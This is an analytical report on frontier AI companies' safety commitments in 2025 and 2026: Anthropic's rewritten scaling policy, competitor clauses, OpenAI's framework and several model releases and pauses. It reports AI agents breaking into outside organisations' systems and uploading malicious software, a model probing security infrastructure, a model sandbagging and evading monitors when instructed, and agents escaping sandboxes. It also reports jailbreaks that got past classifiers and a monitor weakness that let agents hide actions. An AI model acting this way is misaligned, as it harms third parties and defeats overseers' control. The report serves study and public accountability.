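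Despite the argument about one safeguard, the release of GPT-5.3-Codex is also an example of a company keeping commitments. OpenAI had promised to publish its test results and safeguards, and it did so on the day of the release. It gave the American and British government institutes early access and let two outside firms test the model. OpenAI's system card includes unflattering results. Testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably got past one of the main safeguards on a whole set of dangerous requests, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its other layers of protection made up for this and released the model, but it published enough information for readers to dispute that judgment.

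OpenAI also cites its handling of biological risk. It says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts, and that it then treated later models in the GPT-5 series as High in that category. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is consistent with this account.

Google published a model card with Gemini 3.1 Pro, as it should have. Neither Meta nor Anthropic made any of the disputed releases. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with doing more testing than before and with rewarding outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risk. Meta's lack of disputed releases is hard to interpret, though. The institute's reviewers complained that the company does not disclose its thresholds and takes a narrow view of which risks count, so an outsider would have difficulty noticing a breach. Gallagher's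 main complaint about Anthropic is that it changed its rules.

The promises that companies kept were mostly to publish, to test and to let others test. These promises are useful, and keeping them took some effort. OpenAI's testers, for example, spent over 3,500 hours attacking a single part of its cyber safeguards. But none of these promises required a company to hold back a model that was ready to sell. In the disputes over Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a plain reading of the rule did require the company to wait or to limit its own use of the model, but each company gave a reason why the rule did not apply. This fits the critics' prediction, though two cases are a small sample.

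The sample of reported breaches is also biased. The Midas Project searches for violations, and releases that follow all of a company's rules don't make news. Nobody has published a count of the releases that complied, so the rate of breaches is unknown. A company that kept its rules on twenty releases and bent one on the next would look the same on a list of violations as a company that broke its promise on its only release.

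## Why commitments were rewritten, and whether stopping alone would help

A company can rewrite a commitment it finds too burdensome instead of breaking it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Its main reason, which any developer could give, was that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and the world may become more dangerous.

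### From a pledge to public goals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining a series of AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to provide the safeguards (quoted by Mowshowitz in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". If a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

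Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The revision made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research. But it also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and it no longer automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own.

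The central promise remained after these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that wording from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The table draws on both texts and on Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also from GovAI.

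| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards too weak for a model's capabilities | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Starting point for future safeguards | High, but Anthropic may lower them if a rival does less | Lower, but Anthropic will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead |
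| Existing (ASL-3) protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Protection of model weights against theft by states | Required at a later capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | A model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
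| Anthropic's public account of overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

Appendix A of the policy lists two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, it will match their safety, and delay if it has to. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at similar cost, but this does not necessarily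 involve a delay.

Neither promise to delay applies when one careless rival is close behind. They also don't apply when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. If it had four relevant rivals and a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have that evidence about all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴, assuming the chances are independent). The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would carry on with a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The text allows this even if a competitor is only likely to develop one soon.

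Some of the old requirements became public goals. Anthropic sets them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, calls them "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. One goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set this goal in February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027, and met it on 6 October. It built an automated system and compared the results with those of reward programmes run between April and September. This is real progress on a goal in which Anthropic had claimed only moderate confidence, but the company chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

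The risk reports are the main addition. They cover every model Anthropic has deployed publicly and internal models that pose significant extra risk, and they explain why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. This is stricter than the White House accord, which does not define an auditor's independence. But a full outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the risk. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold. Otherwise, the company will "work toward" outside review.

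Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) changed the threshold for automated research so that a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is double the pace expected without AI's help and automation is a plausible cause. For the second condition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed significantly, which can only make that condition harder to meet.

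The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is now broader in one way and narrower in another. It used to cover only weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, and now includes weapons as deadly as COVID-19. But a model must now be able to stand in for scarce world-class experts, when before it only had to "significantly help". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on such changes, so readers don't have to compare the versions themselves.

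Appendix A may soon matter in practice. Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute has criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

### Anthropic's reasons

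Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. The danger to the public comes from all developers together. Anthropic argues that if a responsible developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

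Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives more practical reasons. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. When version 3.0 came out, he wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves once they did. He saw no way to achieve this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar.

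Karnofsky had also expected the evidence of danger to be clearer. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of its model helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped on evidence like this would look alarmist to politicians and help its rivals raise money and recruit. The prospect of a halt also explains the pressure he described to judge models to be below the thresholds.

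Karnofsky still thinks a safety policy can push a company to do difficult but achievable things. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together on protections against jailbreaks, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. He says a voluntary pause was never among his main aims, although he accepts that stopping alone could be right in some circumstances. He declines to promise to do so because he doubts that anyone can reliably describe those circumstances in advance.

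Karnofsky's account fits the critics' prediction better than Anthropic's official account does. The critics expected companies to weaken burdensome commitments as their models approached the relevant thresholds, and Karnofsky describes a company that saw the thresholds approaching and concluded that meeting its commitments would be too burdensome. He would have liked to make the change sooner, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote the rule to release a particular model. But the incentive the critics describe does not depend on a particular release.

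Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and later invoke the competitor exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. But they had wanted more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as to assign a minimum number of staff to safety goals or to get board approval before releasing very capable models.

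Anthropic could also have promised a pause of limited length. It postponed training by at least six weeks in November 2026 without waiting for its rivals, so it could presumably promise to do the same whenever its safeguards fall short. Such a pause would give the company time to find out how serious the problem was, though it would not protect the public from one that takes years to solve.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

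Those who say it did can point to the 2023 text and to what Anthropic's employees said about it. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on these promises, and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder.

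Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy allowed revisions and contained an exception from the start. Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. His colleague Sam Bowman says the company misjudged how governments and rivals would behave. Williams and Freund think that the commitments were always conditional in principle, but that Anthropic let people believe the pledge to pause was binding.

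The competitor exception is a poor defence, though. It applied only when a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic did not claim that a rival had met these conditions, and instead dropped the pledge by rewriting the policy. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen".

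The right to revise is a better defence. Anthropic announced and explained the new text, and neither Mowshowitz nor Williams and Freund accuse it of releasing a model that the old pledge would have stopped, so it withdrew the promise before the promise had prevented a release. Mowshowitz and Habryka both accept that this is more honest than keeping the pledge and quietly ignoring it. Still, a public commitment is worth little if the company can cancel it as soon as it becomes burdensome, and Anthropic had benefited from people's belief that it would keep its pledge. Both men think Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still lose some trust for breaking its word.

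The loss of trust also affects the new policy. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any part of it. He has more confidence in the stands the company takes when an issue arises than in its promises about what it will do later. He cites its refusal in early 2026, despite pressure from the Pentagon, to drop its restrictions on military use of its models.

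### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other companies have made their safeguards depend on rivals, though later than Anthropic. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models when assessing risk. The six included Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's, but not xAI's.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model rated High or Critical without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's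 old exception, which did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction, at least in its wording. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September. It may still lower the security around a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable, and it argues that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry uses them.

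Meta builds the comparison into its danger threshold. A model is over the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each release a model that could guide the same attack. The attack could still happen if either model were missing, so on a literal reading neither is over the threshold. Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in the law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill, so each mine can claim that it made no difference. Some courts hold every mine liable anyway. Meta does not explain how it applies its test, but it could conclude that its model had never needed a safeguard, whereas OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering one.

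All these clauses require a company to know how capable its rivals' models are and how well their safeguards work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. It is hard to see how the company could judge a rival's model more reliably from published test results and marketing.

### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

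Suppose a careful developer adds 1 unit of catastrophic risk and all the others together add 3, for a total of 4. If the careful developer stops, its unit disappears, so the total rises only if the others' risk grows from 3 to more than 4, an increase of more than a third. More generally, the pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the others' risk by more than the careful developer was adding.

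So the other developers have to become more dangerous because the company stopped. It isn't enough for them to continue, or even to be far more dangerous than that company.

The size of *c* creates a difficulty for Anthropic. Its old pledge applied when its safeguards were inadequate, which is when its models might be adding a lot of risk. If its share in the example were 3 units instead of 1, the others' share would have to rise from 3 to more than 6 before the pause did any harm. The collective-action argument works best for a company whose models are already safe, but the old policy did not require such a company to stop.

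The argument that stopping alone could make rivals more dangerous is fairly strong for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. If customers leave a careful company for a careless one, the same people use a worse product and the total harm rises. But a company that pauses work on its next model can keep selling the current one, so it needn't lose all its customers at once. The risk of a catastrophe from a single misuse or a loss of control depends more on how quickly rivals build dangerous models and how well they protect them. If rivals are already going as fast as they can, one company's stopping will not speed them up much.

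If a leading company stopped, its rivals might even slow down, since Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Williams and Freund add that a pause would be a credible signal of danger and might lead governments to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the present political climate. He thinks a company has more influence when it calls for a slowdown while leading the field.

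The loss of safety research is the most serious drawback of a pause, but how much is lost depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops for two months keeps its staff and can go on studying its models. If it stopped for five years while others advanced, it would probably lose its revenue and many of its researchers, and would be studying obsolete models. The argument therefore gives Anthropic a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause, but a much weaker reason not to promise a short one.

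There was no direct evidence for this argument when Anthropic made it. In July 2026 the policy still included the words "has not yet arisen" about the situation, so the argument rested on a forecast. A partial test began that autumn. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI had cancelled a release in September, so Anthropic was not entirely alone.

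Such a pause would support Anthropic's argument only if rivals responded by shortening their tests, weakening their safeguards or bringing releases forward. A rival that releases a model on the date it had already planned has not raised *d*. It would also help to know how many customers left Anthropic, where they went, and whether its safety researchers stayed.

Karnofsky also has doubts about coordination, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see any pause as a chance to overtake them. A promise to stop if others do can help if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. But if Karnofsky is right, Appendix A will achieve little, since a single unwilling company can prevent the appendix's second promise from taking effect.

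### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Even critics of competitor clauses accept that it is often sensible to measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are too rare to estimate a model's total risk with confidence, whereas testers can compare what people achieve with and without the model. The comparison also shows where a safeguard would be wasted. If anyone can download a model that explains how to carry out an attack, a company that blocks the same explanation may inconvenience biologists without stopping an attacker, and its effort would be more useful elsewhere. Biologists reason similarly when a laboratory asks to work with a virus that many others already study, though their work is strictly regulated.

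For misuse, this reasoning holds only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. These conditions often fail. Williams and colleagues think the last is unlikely, since one model may be strong where the other is weak. The reasoning is even weaker for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double the chance with one model.

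Using a rival's model as the baseline causes a further problem, because the baseline moves. Suppose each release may carry 10% more risk than the last, whichever company made it. If the first model has a risk of 100, the next may have 110 and the one after that 121. After eight steps the risk is 100 × 1.1⁸, or about 214, more than double the original, although no company exceeded its limit. If the first model had remained the baseline, every later release would have been limited to 110. Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

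OpenAI's clause partly limits this ratchet. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival it cites, so it can take more risk in response to the riskiest developer, but not as much as that developer. The ratchet then continues only if another company increases its risk first. Anthropic's old exception had no such limit, since it required only that the extra risk be small.

A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology and chemistry, keeps most of the advantages of marginal risk without letting the accepted risk rise as competitors release riskier models. In its July revision, Anthropic also compares a model's help with new biological weapons to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. European transport regulation also uses a relative standard, but it prevents safety from declining by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

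Anthropic's fixed date applies to whether a model has crossed that threshold. When deciding whether to go ahead, the company may still argue that the model adds little risk given what its rivals are doing. If that argument is a major part of the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the risk report. The report must also state when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, so the directors should notice if total risk has been gradually rising. But the policy does not set a level of total risk at which they must refuse.

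## What companies did when models crossed danger thresholds in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 deciding what to do with models they considered dangerous. Both held models back more than once, but not always by choice. In June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend one model and asked OpenAI to restrict another. Over the summer, OpenAI stopped some of its work only after its agents broke into another company's systems.

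### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* (2026) attributes this to acute fears about the model's hacking and biology capabilities. Anthropic gave selected partners access for defensive use. By June, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws, so the restricted release gave defenders time to fix them first.

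Anthropic's restriction on Mythos is one of the clearest cases of voluntary restraint in 2026. Nobody has reported a government order behind it, and the White House began preparing to vet powerful models only afterwards. Anthropic gave up sales, but it was in less danger of being overtaken than most companies would have been. In June it still claimed that the next version, Mythos 5, could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. The public waited about two months for a version of the technology.

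### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger protection, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation, blocked requests that looked like dangerous cyber work. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch.

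According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody probably would eventually. The company's first apology was for initially obscuring from users when the safeguards were applying. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

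On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known case of the United States using its export-control powers in this way.

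The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard across the industry, it would essentially halt new releases.

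This argument from marginal risk is fairly strong, because the comparison included models much weaker than Fable 5. If the argument is right, the order took nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only one technique. In mid-June, officials could not know whether Amazon had found the worst weakness in the safeguards or whether worse ones remained. However, they could have asked for more tests while the model stayed on sale, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the national security concern.

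Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

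The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments before the US lifted the controls. Anthropic's list of these commitments includes early access for government testers to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official would describe a licence in the same way, although Congress had created no licensing system for AI models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

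Anthropic considered the suspension a mistake, so it is weak evidence about voluntary restraint. It does show that the government could stop a frontier model within hours under existing law, but the government had no public standard for doing so. Anthropic, which supports giving officials the power to block unsafe models, objected that this order had not come from a transparent process based on technical facts.

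### GPT-5.6 Sol

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Fable 5 was offline, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI began with a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and released it to the public on 9 July. The request was not an order, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company whose model worried officials, so its compliance is weak evidence of what it would have done without government pressure.

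OpenAI did not rate Sol as Critical for cybersecurity. It had added detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, and had blocked jailbreaks found by automated attacks. In September, OpenAI published test results for Sol as a comparison with a later model. They show how much depended on these protections. Sol itself refused only 59% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. In another test, with its usual safeguards removed, it tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs when it should have been solving its assigned task.

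Customers never had access to Sol without those safeguards, so the figures do not prove that releasing it was unsafe. They matter more for OpenAI's own laboratories, where researchers run models without the safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. The company said it would expand testing, slow development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

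Further tests pointed to a Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser. It also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

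OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company would not say that day when Astra would be broadly available. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced cyber functions from its first few testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

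The evidence for the safeguards was better than for any earlier OpenAI model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past them, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers and account monitoring give OpenAI further chances to stop an attack. The monitoring can also interrupt ordinary customers' long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking.

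OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone of its own accord. Astra never targeted the security infrastructure in the test where Sol had done so in 56% of runs. Across more than 54,000 simulated tasks from the company's own programming work, it was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly in an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

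OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. There is no evidence that Astra hid anything in the test it passed so well. Still, good test behaviour is less reassuring when a model is better at concealing bad behaviour. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that weakened its own case.

Outsiders helped attack the safeguards, but OpenAI made the decision to release Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. The public learned of the Critical rating two days before the rollout began. OpenAI published the full system card with the release, so outside critics could not examine the evidence beforehand.

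### What the framework required

OpenAI's framework does not forbid releasing a model rated Critical, so the rollout is consistent with it. The development work that continued in August is harder to reconcile with the framework. In its table of danger thresholds, OpenAI wrote that at the Critical level for cybersecurity it would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

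In August, OpenAI said it had "slowed" model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements and went ahead, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Meanwhile, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcements of 1 and 3 September apply the framework to Astra without mentioning a new version of the framework.

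OpenAI has a reasonable defence for not halting completely. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the necessary protections, and the August post describes them in some detail: stronger isolation for any program a model writes, tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. These measures were at least partly in place by the time OpenAI confirmed the rating. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to learn how dangerous Astra was.

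OpenAI had been stricter with itself in February, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level. If it had treated Astra the same way, the halt would have begun on 7 August, before OpenAI published any of the new requirements. The August post also probably doesn't amount to a standard. It lists what OpenAI was doing, but an outsider could not use it to judge when a protection was too weak for a Critical model.

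OpenAI therefore carried out part of the halt that its framework called for, and wrote the conditions for ending it while the work was going on. The missing update matters less, because it was expected but not promised. Both show that the company reached its highest danger level before it had finished deciding what that level required.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It shelved the release in late September because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. No law or government order is known to have required this. Supporters of voluntary commitments would hope to see companies respond to poor test results in this way.

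However, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, less than two months after shelving 6.1. It may have fixed the problem quickly, in which case the system worked, but an outsider would need to compare the two models on the same tests to know.

### Harm before release

From spring to September, models under test or in training reached real computer systems outside the companies building them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers around the world use, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

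OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, days after the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

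These incidents began with models that were still inside the company, not with customers. Most of the safeguards that companies advertise are meant to stop users from misusing a finished product. OpenAI later tested the protections that its customers' models had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, the agents were dangerous partly because OpenAI was running them without those protections.

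To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to see what it can do without its safeguards, so OpenAI's framework tells them to use a version that rarely refuses. The test is therefore safe only if the model cannot escape the sandbox, the environment where the test runs. As models get better at hacking, testing them becomes more important but also more dangerous, because they get better at escaping from sandboxes too.

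Internal deployment adds to the risk. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public sees it. During that time the model often has access to the company's code and computers, and it may be more capable than anything on sale. Withholding it from customers does not reduce this risk, and may prolong the period in which the company works with a powerful model that few outsiders have examined.

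Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had covered important agents that the company uses only internally. It also contained the rule on misalignment safeguards that OpenAI decided in February did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of failure such safeguards are meant to prevent, but it doesn't prove that the February decision was wrong, because it involved a different model and happened during an evaluation.

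OpenAI's framework also sets a very high threshold for severe harm, which must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing its agents did in 2026 came close to that. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had kept the risk of severe harm low, even though its agents had intruded on other organisations' systems that year.

OpenAI has since changed how it describes the danger. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. During research, the company tries to contain models in sandboxes. Once staff start using a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.

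### The pauses that followed

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately and let some resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

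Altman explained that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra was showing misalignment, although two weeks later OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model yet. Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By the end of August, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

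OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training and evaluation run in which a model used tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detected it. That would have been fast enough to cut short a three-day attack, but not one that did its damage in minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, a substantial increase for a company to accept when no law requires it.

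These measures did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI contained it and again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways and found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used. The company fixed the flaws, tightened controls on internet access, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

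OpenAI says the exercise found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public knows how long OpenAI stopped and what it says it changed, but largely has to rely on OpenAI's word about how good the repairs are.

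Each pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. The company said the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses were also reactive, as OpenAI could have extended its monitoring in the spring but did so only after its agents had attacked a real company.

### Anthropic's delay and the doubts among staff

Anthropic's decisions in November had no such trigger. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Some press reports treated these two measures as one. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, so the postponement concerns a model that does not yet exist. Customers can still use the current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier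 Claude model pretraining to January*).

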